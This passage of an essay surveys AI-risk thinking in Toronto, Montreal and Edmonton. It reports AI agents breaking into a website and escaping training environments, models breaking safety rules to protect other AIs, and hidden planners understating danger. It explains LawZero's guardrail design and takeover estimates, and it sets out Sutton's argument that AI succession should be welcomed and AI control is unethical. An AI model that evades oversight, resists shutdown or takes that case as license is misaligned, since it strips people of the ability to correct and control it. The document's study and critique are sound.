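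In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails.

None of these measures would settle what happens once a system is smarter than its supervisors. Hinton addressed that problem at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 by returning to the example of the mother and baby. He proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI so that it would keep caring for people after it became smarter than them. Nobody knows how to do this. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Hinton objects that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

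An AI with a mother's instincts toward humans would still be in charge, however kindly it treated them. Hinton tends not to emphasize this consequence, but it makes his best hope a form of succession. He told Channel 4 that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence, which suggests that he accepts succession as necessary for survival more than he welcomes it.

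### The concern finds a home at the university

Hinton's base for this work is the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto, where he sits on the advisory board. In January 2026 the university announced in *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* that Good Ventures, an American foundation, had given US$700,000 for his safety work. The gift came almost three years after he began his warnings, so it cannot have prompted them, but it does help sustain interest in the subject in Toronto.

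Although Hinton is on its board, the Schwartz Reisman Institute studies many subjects besides extinction. It reports that 22 of its members presented work on topics including labour, care, surveillance and data justice at a 2026 conference of science and technology scholars, and that others took 13 papers to a conference on fairness and accountability.

David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the institute, comes from mainstream machine learning. According to the listing for his talk *Avoiding A.I. Disasters*, he helped shape the field that combines deep learning with probability and won best-paper awards at its leading conferences. He now also works on tests that would show when a model has become too powerful for people to oversee.

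His best-known argument about risk is that people could lose the ability to change society's course even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit and four others, starts from the observation that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each employer has a reason to replace staff, and those who refuse lose business to those who don't. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to people who no longer earn wages. These changes reinforce each other, since economic power brings political influence and governments set the rules for business.

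Duvenaud's argument avoids the weakest part of Hinton's case, the claim that AI agents will want lasting control. It depends instead on the political claim that voters would let their institutions become less responsive to them while they could still vote. Oil states give this some support, because rulers who do not need to tax their citizens have often given them little say. But Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, so the argument is probably strongest for countries whose institutions are already weak. It is also only partly a Toronto argument, because most of Duvenaud's co-authors worked outside Canada.

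Toronto's concern about AI risk is most public in the Hinton Lectures. Hinton founded them with the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto organisation that serves the financial industry, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*. Owain Evans was the lecturer in 2025, the second year of the series according to the Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures™*. He had found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others.

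Paul Christiano, who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, gave the lectures on 9, 10 and 11 November 2026. According to Wells, Christiano said that if development continued as fast as possible, the chance of an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip", and he saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He hoped that governments would slow development sharply, but thought that the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. He was much more alarmed than his host, Hinton, although Christiano was estimating the chance of a takeover and Hinton the chance of extinction.

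The insurer Manulife and the telephone company Telus helped to pay for these evenings. Manulife was the presenting partner, Telus sponsored an evening, and an executive from each joined Christiano on stage to discuss self-improving AI, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Some large Canadian companies evidently do not share the fear that talk of catastrophe is bad for business. Toronto has supplied the host, the hall and much of the prestige, but most of the technical argument has come from California. Evans and Christiano both work in the San Francisco Bay Area, as did Jacob Steinhardt, who gave the first lectures in 2024.

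### Dissent among Hinton's own colleagues

Toronto's best-known sceptics come from the same school. Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst, co-founders of the language-model company Cohere, both worked with Hinton at Google, and Hinton invested early in Cohere. They know his arguments well, and they also have a commercial interest in the technology.

In April 2023 Gomez worried that "concerns informed by science fiction" would obscure the real problems of putting AI to use. In one scenario that circulated at the time, an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory to obtain a body. Gomez thought superhuman intelligence entirely possible, but he told Snyder that such outcomes would require people to give AI access to nearly all of society's most sensitive systems, which he found "virtually unthinkable". That summer he called an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development absurd. But when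 asked about Hinton at a Toronto conference, he said "when he talks, I listen", and that he shared the worry about existential risk but to a different degree, according to *AI Risks*, BetaKit's report from the event.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened Gomez's point about access, because OpenAI's agents broke into a website for software developers without anyone giving them access. Still, that is far short of running power stations and armies, and he could reasonably say that the hard part of the scenario has yet to happen.

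Frosst disagrees with Hinton more fundamentally, about what neural networks are. On stage with Hinton in June 2025, he described language models as "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree", while Hinton thought them quite close to humans, according to the University of Toronto. A system could take control without feeling anything, so whether it has feelings has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. Its abilities matter more, and Frosst was sceptical about those too. He told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that systems which predict the next word were doing something very different from people, and that existing technology was not sufficient to reach human-level general intelligence. He accepted that AI safety was important but disputed the extent and nature of the risks Hinton described. Both founders made these remarks before AI agents began to escape from their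 training environments.

Another Toronto founder, Mike Murchison of the chatbot company Ada, argued in 2023 that AI policy should address productivity as well as safety.

The Vector Institute has a more practical outlook than either Hinton or his critics. It started with corporate and public money, and Ontario wanted it to help produce 1,000 graduates a year from applied master's programmes in AI. With those obligations, it has to spend much of its time on training and on helping firms use AI, and it has little reason to take a position on human extinction. Its researchers can still study the dangers. In 2026 Nicolas Papernot, a Vector faculty member, led a University of Toronto team that found a new kind of computer worm, which hackers could build with free AI models and aim at any device connected to the internet.

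## Montreal and its public ethics debate

Montreal's AI researchers, like Toronto's, became known for their work on neural networks. Bengio started a small group at the Université de Montréal in 1993, and much of its early work was on networks that estimate probabilities. In 2003 he and three co-authors published a network that estimated how likely each word was to come next in a sentence, as language models still do. The group grew into Mila. By the end of 2023 it had brought together more than 1,000 researchers in a former working-class district, near laboratories of Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Google, according to Dawn (2023).

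Quebec pays for part of this, mostly for economic reasons. In February 2026, Mila announced C$36 million from the province to train and attract researchers and help businesses adopt AI (Mila, 2026). The economy minister, Jean Boulet, said that AI talent was essential "to create wealth" and that Quebec would develop AI "in an ethical and responsible manner". Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, called responsible AI a competitive advantage, and nobody at the announcement mentioned extinction.

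Montreal's debate about AI ethics follows a Quebec tradition of consulting the public on difficult subjects. Since 1978, Quebecers have been able to question developers at the province's environmental hearings, and in 2007 a commission toured Quebec to hear their views on religious accommodation. The province also has a standing commission on ethics in science and technology. Its president, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, joined the team that wrote Montreal's declaration on AI.

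### The Montreal Declaration

The Université de Montréal began the process on 3 November 2017. Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had suggested seven values as a starting point: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Over three months, more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders discussed them in 15 workshops, according to the university's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. After an introduction to AI and its ethical problems, participants split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator. The organisers gave every group a story set in 2025 and asked it to recommend what Quebec should do.

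In one story, a program called AlterEgo detects learning disabilities for a primary school teacher. The group wanted to know who could see the data and whether a child would have to live with the resulting profile for the rest of his schooling. In another, a robot called Vigilo looks after Soline, an elderly woman with dementia, and her family can check every interaction at any time. Participants liked that she could stay at home but doubted that she would want her relatives to know everything about her. A third group discussed a couple whose refrigerator and watches send details of their diet and sleep to their health insurer, and proposed overhauling consumer protection law.

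These are sensible worries, and the format made them likely. The organisers had chosen the subjects of education, health, justice, work and smart cities. People discussing a classroom or a refrigerator seven years in the future will think about privacy and fairness, but have little reason to think about a machine outwitting its makers.

The university published the final text with Quebec's public research fund on 4 December 2018, and Mila invited everyone to sign it, according to Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The declaration had ten unranked principles: well-being, respect for autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, caution, responsibility and sustainable development. Caution was not among the original seven values.

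Under the caution principle of the Montréal Declaration (2018), everyone who develops AI must anticipate its harmful consequences as far as possible and take steps to avoid them. Four of the principle's five clauses say that developers should limit harmful uses of research that can also do good, test their systems before release, protect personal data and publish dangerous flaws. The tests must be open to public authorities, which is close to what Hinton asked American senators for eight years later. In the remaining clause, the drafters considered it prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm if its misuse endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence".

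None of the ten principles mentions extinction or loss of control. The drafters came closest when they reserved the decision to kill for human beings and required that people always be able to verify that an AI system is doing what they programmed it to do. Their condition for secrecy would also exclude most arguments about extinction, which concern an event of unknown probability and enormous severity. Bengio later appealed to the precautionary principle for risks of that kind, which went beyond the idea of caution in the text he had helped write.

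### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio sat on the declaration's scientific team, and Patriquin describes him as one of the main forces behind it. At the time he did not take existential risk seriously. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews by Martin Ford, he dismissed scenarios of AI escaping human control as science fiction and said they were incompatible with how people were building AI, though he was glad somebody was studying them. He also thought such fears might distract from more pressing problems, such as autonomous weapons and political advertising.

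When Yoshua Bengio tried ChatGPT in early 2023, its command of language impressed him but its rate of progress alarmed him, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. He began to fear that AI would become an existential danger if it fell into the wrong hands or turned against its makers. That spring he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. By December, *Dawn* reported, he was warning of "a new species" whose decisions could endanger humans.

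Bengio has since tried to explain why so many of his colleagues were not persuaded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points to motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what suits one's interests. Those interests may be money, power or the wish to see oneself as doing good. A researcher who has spent decades on a technology she expects to cure diseases will not easily accept that it might kill people. Bengio described having this difficulty himself in an August 2023 essay about the psychology of AI researchers.

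This is a believable account of his own delay, but it doesn't help much as an argument about risk, because people can have bad motives for a correct opinion. It also applies to both sides. Bengio now runs a laboratory that raises money to prevent catastrophe, and a critic could say that this gives him an interest in believing that one is coming. The 2025 paper makes a stronger argument when it reports knowing of no compelling reason to treat the risks as insignificant, which at least invites critics to supply one.

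### An AI without goals

Bengio came to think that warnings were not enough. In the spring of 2024 he started the work that became LawZero, which he launched as a non-profit in June 2025. By July 2026 about 40 people worked there, in Mila's building. They are developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without having goals of its own.

The idea depends on separating intelligence from agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Bengio and his co-authors think that today's training methods mix the two. A language model may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the texts it learns to continue. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then teaches it to choose its words for their effect. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to verify such systems, gives the example of "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules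 to protect other AIs. Imitation of people is a plausible explanation, since this behavior doesn't advance the user's goal and puts the model itself at risk.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that should teach an AI system that people flatter, lie and plead for their lives without teaching it to do the same. They first change how the training data records claims. If somebody has written that red is the best colour, the record becomes "this person said that red is the best colour", which is true whatever anyone thinks of red. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as plain facts. For every other claim, the system has to consider whether its truth would help explain why someone made it.

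A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how probable one statement is, given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach by starting from some initial beliefs and updating them on all the data. If P₀ stands for the initial beliefs and D for the data, the Predictor's answer to "how likely is y, given x?" should approach

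P₀(y | x, D).

For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each one, and a person can read the statements afterwards.

The last part is a guardrail made of ordinary program code. Before another AI carries out an action, such as installing a software patch, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the action. It blocks the action if the natural logarithm of the odds of harm would rise by more than a set limit. For example, an action that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the odds about tenfold and their logarithm by about 2.3. The guardrail applies the same check to the Predictor's own answers, since an answer can also do harm.

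One training rule, meant to keep the Predictor free of goals, forbids engineers to reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people used its predictions. A stock market forecaster with a large following and a bonus for accuracy has a reason to make his forecasts come true. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so it would gain nothing by influencing events to match its predictions. The rule excludes the usual kind of reinforcement learning, so Bengio's remedy stays close to what his group had always done, training networks to estimate probabilities. Someone who had spent a career on reinforcement learning would probably not have thought of it, or would have doubted that it could produce much intelligence.

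### Could it develop goals anyway?

The Predictor might acquire goals by accident, even if nobody rewards it for pursuing them. Training could produce a network containing a hidden planner that answers honestly almost all the time but understates the danger when it matters.

Bengio and colleagues reply with a counting argument. They consider harms that no single mistake could cause. To bring one about from behind the guardrail, the Predictor would have to call many dangerous actions safe, and its errors would have to fit together over many questions. Among all the possible Predictors at a given level of training error, very few go wrong in such a coordinated way, and nothing in the training rewards a network for being one of them. The authors prove that, under their assumptions,

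probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Suppose that one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and that training makes such Predictors a thousand times more common. The probability of getting one is then at most one in a million.

Those figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The proof is only as reassuring as the case that C and R are small. R probably is small, for the reason the paper gives. C is more doubtful. The paper argues that any connection between being dangerous and doing well in training would be a coincidence. But a network that predicts people well must work out how people pursue their goals, and it might use the same machinery to pursue goals of its own. If it did, the connection would not be a coincidence,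 and C could be large.

The authors admit that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which reading its explanations would not reveal. They answer that a hidden planner would still have to make the coordinated errors that the theorem covers, so the risk again depends on the size of C. They have also specified what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but do not yet have a complete method for doing it. Their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and until then the case for Scientist AI is mainly theoretical.

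Scientist AI leaves a serious gap around misuse, because it's easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. A user can ask which action would best achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and said that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails. *AI Safety* also treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that needs independent verification. Bengio's technical programme therefore doesn't replace the regulation he asks for.

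### Servants or successors

Scientist AI is also Bengio's answer to the question of whether AI should replace humanity. The 2025 paper notes that some people want this, either because they see it as a natural step in evolution or because they value intelligence highly and human flourishing little. Bengio and his coauthors compare superintelligent agents to an invasive species, since companies are designing AI to do what humans now do, and native species often fare badly against such competitors. They ask whether we want to build "our peers or even our superiors" or technology that can serve us.

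Bengio wants technology that serves people. Hinton's best hope is a superintelligence that cares for humans as a mother cares for her children, which would still leave it in charge. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would have no goals, and therefore no reason to take charge. Yet he does not rule out superintelligence, and one of the purposes he gives for Scientist AI is to help researchers build smarter systems more safely.

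Bengio's Scientist AI design deals better with an AI that seizes power than with people who give power away. If banks, hospitals and ministries came to act only on what the guardrail allowed, Scientist AI and whoever set its limits would have great influence, even though the system was not designed to seek it. Duvenaud's worry in Toronto, that people could lose their say even if every AI did as its owner asked, also applies to an AI that only makes honest predictions.

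### Who pays for LawZero

Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero started with US$30 million from donors and that a Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total to more than US$35 million by August 2025. Its other backers include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the funders of existential risk research that Fortune named.

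Government support for LawZero came later. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that listed LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The same month, Solomon announced that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). On 16 September the two countries promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Solomon has cited C$150 million, which would be half of that. LawZero will use the money to open a Berlin office and secure computing power from two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

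Bengio made LawZero a non-profit partly to protect it from market and government pressure. Two governments have now promised it several times what its donors had given by August 2025. The governments may not interfere, but their goals differ somewhat from his. Solomon said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that Canadians build AI on their own terms. A government with those priorities might lose interest in a guardrail that worked well but was owned by someone else. By contrast, Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero, told Patriquin that his staff would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's.

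### Krueger's call to stop

Two days before the announcement, another Mila professor, David Krueger, called for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Krueger did his graduate work at Mila and now teaches at the Université de Montréal. According to his official biography, he aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

Krueger was responding to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had just published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Krueger welcomed it but told Vennavally-Rao that such plans were "not going far enough, fast enough" (*Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, 2026).

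Bengio and Krueger agree about the danger but differ over how much to expect from engineering. Bengio hopes that a safer kind of AI will make international agreement easier, because countries could have many of the benefits without the worst risks. Under a moratorium, countries would have to give up those benefits first, when they have the least reason to trust one another. But a moratorium does not depend on anyone solving a hard technical problem in time. If Christiano is right that a takeover could come within three years, a laboratory that hopes to show its first products in 2027 may be too late, and Krueger's demand seems less extreme.

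### Ethics and extinction in one city

Some Montreal researchers think the concern about extinction is misdirected. Sasha Luccioni, who worked with Bengio at Mila on images of the effects of climate change, gave a 2023 TED talk called *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*. She argued that worrying about future extinction distracts people from harms already happening, including the energy that models consume, their use of artists' work without consent, and their biases. Joelle Pineau has also been sceptical of talk about extinction. She served with Bengio on the declaration's scientific team while directing Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal, and later led AI research for the whole company. These jobs gave her a professional stake in how governments treated large models. Luccioni's criticisms, however, were as uncomfortable for the industry as Bengio's.

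Bengio himself made Luccioni's complaint about distraction in 2018. The complaint would be strong if the extinction question took money and attention from everything else, but there is little sign of this in Canadian policy. The protection chapter of the June 2026 federal strategy dealt mainly with present harms like those discussed in the Montreal workshops. LawZero's first donors included foundations that specialise in existential risk and would probably not have spent the same money on fairness in hiring. Competition for public attention is harder to rule out, since front-page space is limited and Bengio has appeared there often.

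Years of public debate about ethics may instead have prepared Montreal for the warnings. Some of the people involved in that debate now work on AI safety. Catherine Régis, a law professor on the declaration's team, helps direct research for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The debate had also made it normal for a computer scientist in Montreal to discuss the fate of society with philosophers and the public. It had produced a demand for tests before release, which Bengio could extend to much larger dangers.

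Montreal's ethics debate did not give Bengio his fear of losing control of AI. He spent a year helping to write the 2018 Montreal Declaration and still regarded loss of control as science fiction. ChatGPT changed his mind. Hinton, in Toronto, changed his in the same few months without having helped to write anything like the declaration. The ethics tradition probably had more influence on how Bengio and his supporters argue. Be Giant's essay on LawZero begins with discrimination in hiring and chatbots that worsen their users' delusions, before turning to what it calls the deeper problem, that nobody fully controls these systems. It also promises an AI "answerable to public institutions", a phrase that would have fitted into the declaration.

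## Edmonton and the case for AI successors

Richard Sutton, the best-known AI researcher in Edmonton, tells audiences that people should be proud to build machines that will one day succeed them. He thinks that a system without goals isn't intelligent, whereas Bengio, in Montreal, proposes AI without goals as a remedy for AI risk. Since 2003, Sutton has worked in a university department that first became known for its work on computer checkers.

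### From checkers to reinforcement learning

The University of Alberta founded Canada's first computing science department in 1964, with five academics and an 800-pound computer, according to the Edmonton magazine Edify. Jonathan Schaeffer arrived twenty years later and built Chinook, the first program to win a human world championship in any game, according to iCORE's *High Performance Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In 2007 his team solved checkers, proving that two perfect players will always draw. Chinook relied mainly on searching possible moves and consulting a large database of endgames, and did not teach itself the game by trial and error.

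Poker is harder in one respect, because players can't see each other's cards. In 2015 Michael Bowling's group solved a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bets, and its next program, DeepStack, beat professionals at the no-limit version. Amii also credits Bowling's team with turning a set of old Atari video games into a standard test for reinforcement learning.

Provincial money moved the department towards machine learning. According to the research agency Alberta Innovates, the Alberta government put C$500 million into an endowment at the start of the century and held a competition to create research groups in promising fields. Schaeffer and three colleagues won with a proposal for a machine-learning centre, which opened in 2002 and later became Amii. Bowling told *Business in Edmonton* that this was the "critical, distinct moment" for AI in the city. Greiner (2002) announced in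 *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning* that the centre was hiring at nearly every level and would start with bioinformatics and computer games.

Sutton came the next year, partly because of American politics. He had already written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto. A second provincial fund, iCORE, gave him C$600,000 a year for five years, according to iCORE's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The university added C$2.7 million towards a total budget of C$6.75 million for a team that was to include ten graduate students. By 2017 the province had invested more than C$40 million in the university's AI research over fifteen years.

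The province hoped for new industries. iCORE explained Sutton's field with examples such as flying a helicopter and scheduling elevators, and did not mention successors to humanity. The money gave researchers time. Schaeffer told Edify that most Canadian research programmes ran for one year, sometimes three, whereas his centre had been funded continuously for fifteen. Like CIFAR's grants to Hinton, Alberta's funding helps explain how Sutton could persist with an unfashionable approach, but it does not explain why he welcomes succession.

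Edmonton's research on games may explain a little more of Sutton's attitude. People who write game-playing programs count it as a success when a machine beats the best human, and Sutton told Patel that he found the patient chess of DeepMind's AlphaZero "gratifying". But Schaeffer and Bowling built their reputations on games, and neither is known for views like Sutton's.

Edmonton's graduates took their methods to DeepMind in London. David Silver, who wrote his doctorate under Sutton, brought the Go project that became AlphaGo, according to Hemmadi's *Star DeepMind researcher with Alberta roots launches new startup* (2026). Sutton had been DeepMind's first adviser. In 2017 the company opened its first office outside Britain, in Edmonton, with ten employees under Sutton, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, according to Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton* (2017).

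Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed DeepMind's Edmonton office in January 2023. Snyder and Hemmadi (2023), in *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*, connected the decision with ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business. The office did basic research on reinforcement learning and apparently little on language models. Google's explanation was that the office was costly to run because it was DeepMind's only one in a building Google did not own.

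Sutton planned a donor-funded non-profit called OpenMind Research, joined the start-up Keen Technologies, and left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit reports that their long-term aim is an agent with a trillion adjustable connections that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs.

### An agent that never stops learning

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a research programme in twelve steps, the eleventh of which is also called Oak. In the plan, an agent repeatedly acts on its environment and receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. It learns at every time step for as long as it runs, with no separate training period.

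Chatbots usually stop learning before their release. "We don't have learning systems; we have learned systems," Sutton complained in 2021. He thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients like, which no collection of text contains.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Sutton's best-known invention, temporal-difference learning, deals with the delay by giving the agent an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from any situation. In its simplest form, the agent calculates after each move

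δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation),

where r is the reward it has just received. Suppose that winning at chess is worth 1 and everything before the end is worth 0. If taking a piece raises a player's estimate of her chances from 0.50 to 0.65, δ is 0.15. The agent corrects its earlier estimate upwards and becomes more likely to make such moves, although the game is far from over. Sutton told Patel that the same process could guide someone who spends ten years building a company, because each sign of progress rewards the step that led to it.

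An agent of this kind would look much more like an individual than a chatbot does. Copies of a chatbot keep the same connections whoever uses them, but two of Sutton's agents would grow apart as soon as their experiences differed, each with its own history and habits. He told Patel that his standard example of an agent is a person. Like Hinton, he sees that copying what one machine has learned into another could save effort, but he also warns that you could "lose your mind this way" if viruses or hidden goals came with the knowledge.

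In a speech in Edmonton in May 2023, Sutton described ChatGPT as "Tool AI", which is powerful only when a person uses it. He wants to create "Agent AI", which he compared to a child of humanity, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*. Most of his moral arguments about AI address the worries people have about a child, which are how to treat it and what it will become, rather than the worry about who holds a tool.

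It is less clear how far the agent's goals would be its own. Sutton told Patel that the reward function, the rule that turns events into reward, is "arbitrary". It could favour winning at chess or, for a squirrel, finding nuts. A designer has to choose the reward function for an AI. People did not choose their own pleasures and pains either, yet they still call their aims their own, so Sutton's comparison still holds. However, people can hold a designer responsible for that choice, which they cannot do with evolution.

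The features that make Sutton's agent resemble a person alarm Hinton and Bengio. An agent with a long-term goal may adopt subgoals, such as preventing people from switching it off. Bengio wants his Predictor to learn from fixed data because it would then gain nothing by influencing events. Sutton makes the same observation about language models but considers it a flaw. He told Patel that predicting the next word is not a real goal because it "doesn't change the world".

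Continual learning also weakens one of Hinton's safeguards, approval before release, as for a medicine. This safeguard depends on the product staying the same after approval, but an agent that keeps learning could pass its tests in March and behave differently by June.

Sutton's paradigm may explain why ChatGPT did not alarm him in early 2023, when it changed the minds of Hinton and Bengio. They had spent decades on networks that learn representations of words, and they saw their own methods working much faster than they had expected. Sutton saw ChatGPT as a system that mimicked people, and in 2026 he credited language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But this explains only his calm about chatbots, since he also expects superintelligence that has goals.

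Later events have undercut his confidence that tools would stay tools. In the 2023 speech he rejected the fear that Tool AI would turn into Agent AI, because this "doesn't happen by chance, it takes a lot of work". It did take a lot of work, but companies did that work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of the technology he had classed as a tool. They don't learn continually, as the agents he envisioned would, but they pursued a task through obstacles people had put in their way.

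### Why Sutton thinks succession is inevitable

Sutton gave Patel an argument in four steps, and he used the same four in Shanghai in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

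He concludes that the leading role will pass to AI or to technologically augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps.

The lack of agreement matters to the argument because a united humanity could decide not to build superintelligence. But people can agree to forbid one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that shared little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is far more profitable than those chemicals and easier to develop in secret, so a ban might well fail, but that doesn't make succession inevitable. The argument also doesn't specify when succession will happen. Sutton would be right whether it took ten years or a thousand, but the difference is enormous for people alive now.

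Sutton's claim about power is very close to Hinton's claim that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, and it has the same exceptions, such as generals who obey presidents. Their agreement is striking because many critics of the extinction argument attack this premise, while Sutton's argument depends on it.

Sutton does not infer that the machines would destroy us. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that when Sutton spoke in Toronto in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. The claim holds only if most of natural history is left out, since humans have driven many species to extinction, often by taking their land without meaning them any harm. Sutton himself suggested to Patel that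 people might be like the Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*, which is not a reassuring comparison, because the Neanderthals died out.

### Why he thinks people should welcome it

Even if all four steps are true, they do not make succession good, because something inevitable, such as death, can still be bad. Sutton recognises this, and told Patel that the possible futures include both good and bad outcomes. He has separate reasons for his optimism.

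Sutton was making some of these arguments well before ChatGPT. In 2018 he told Edify that the fear of general AI was a fear of "the other", and that AI was a very human thing. In 2023 he gave a talk in Shanghai called *AI Succession*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 340*, that Sutton expected that humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully. Turing Post quoted Sutton that year as saying that having AIs as successors "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

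One of Sutton's reasons for welcoming AI successors is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would mean they had succeeded. He also argues from what he calls the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which spreads by replication. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but people who designed a mind would understand it and could change it deliberately. Designed minds could also design others. Sutton ranks their arrival among the four great stages of the universe and says we should be proud of our part in it.

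The cosmic view doesn't show that AI succession would be good, because an important event can be a bad one. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was also a turning point in the history of life. Sutton's own research plan casts doubt on the claim that people would understand their successors. It calls for agents that start with as simple a design as possible and become complex through long experience of a complex world. Their designers would understand how the agents learn but not necessarily what they had learned, which would determine how they treated people.

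Sutton added that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to welcome successors, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He thought humanity's record was far from perfect and the current situation "pretty bad", which made him open to change.

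Patel then asked what kind of change. A Russian in the 1900s might reasonably have thought that the tsar was governing badly, but would still have wanted to know what would replace him before supporting a revolution. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to have things always go well for humans because they were here first. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wishes, because people want different things and would come into conflict.

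This is the weakest of his replies. Most people have little say over the future, but the few who design superintelligent agents would have a great deal, and Sutton is trying to become one of them. Building a successor is also a way of deciding how the future should develop. If imposing one's wishes on everyone else is aggressive, it isn't obvious why the aggressor is the person who wants to wait rather than the person who goes ahead.

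Patel's last comparison was to raising children. Good parents, he said, don't plan for their son to become president, but they try to make him honest and unwilling to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said this had never stopped parents from educating their children. Sutton then partly agreed. He accepted teaching general principles and proposed one himself, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

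That principle is hard to combine with the four steps. If power will flow to the most intelligent beings whatever anyone decides, people can't refuse succession, so it isn't voluntary. Sutton could reply that individuals might still choose whether to augment their minds or work with AIs, but anyone who declined would live in a world that others ran. For the whole change to be voluntary, people would need some way to delay it or set conditions on it, and Sutton opposes most of the ways that governments have proposed.

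### Fear and central control

Sutton first objected to controlling AI on moral grounds. In Toronto in 2023, he said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are best and unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. People live together peacefully without all wanting the same things, and he thought some AIs could join them on similar terms, more as citizens than as tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

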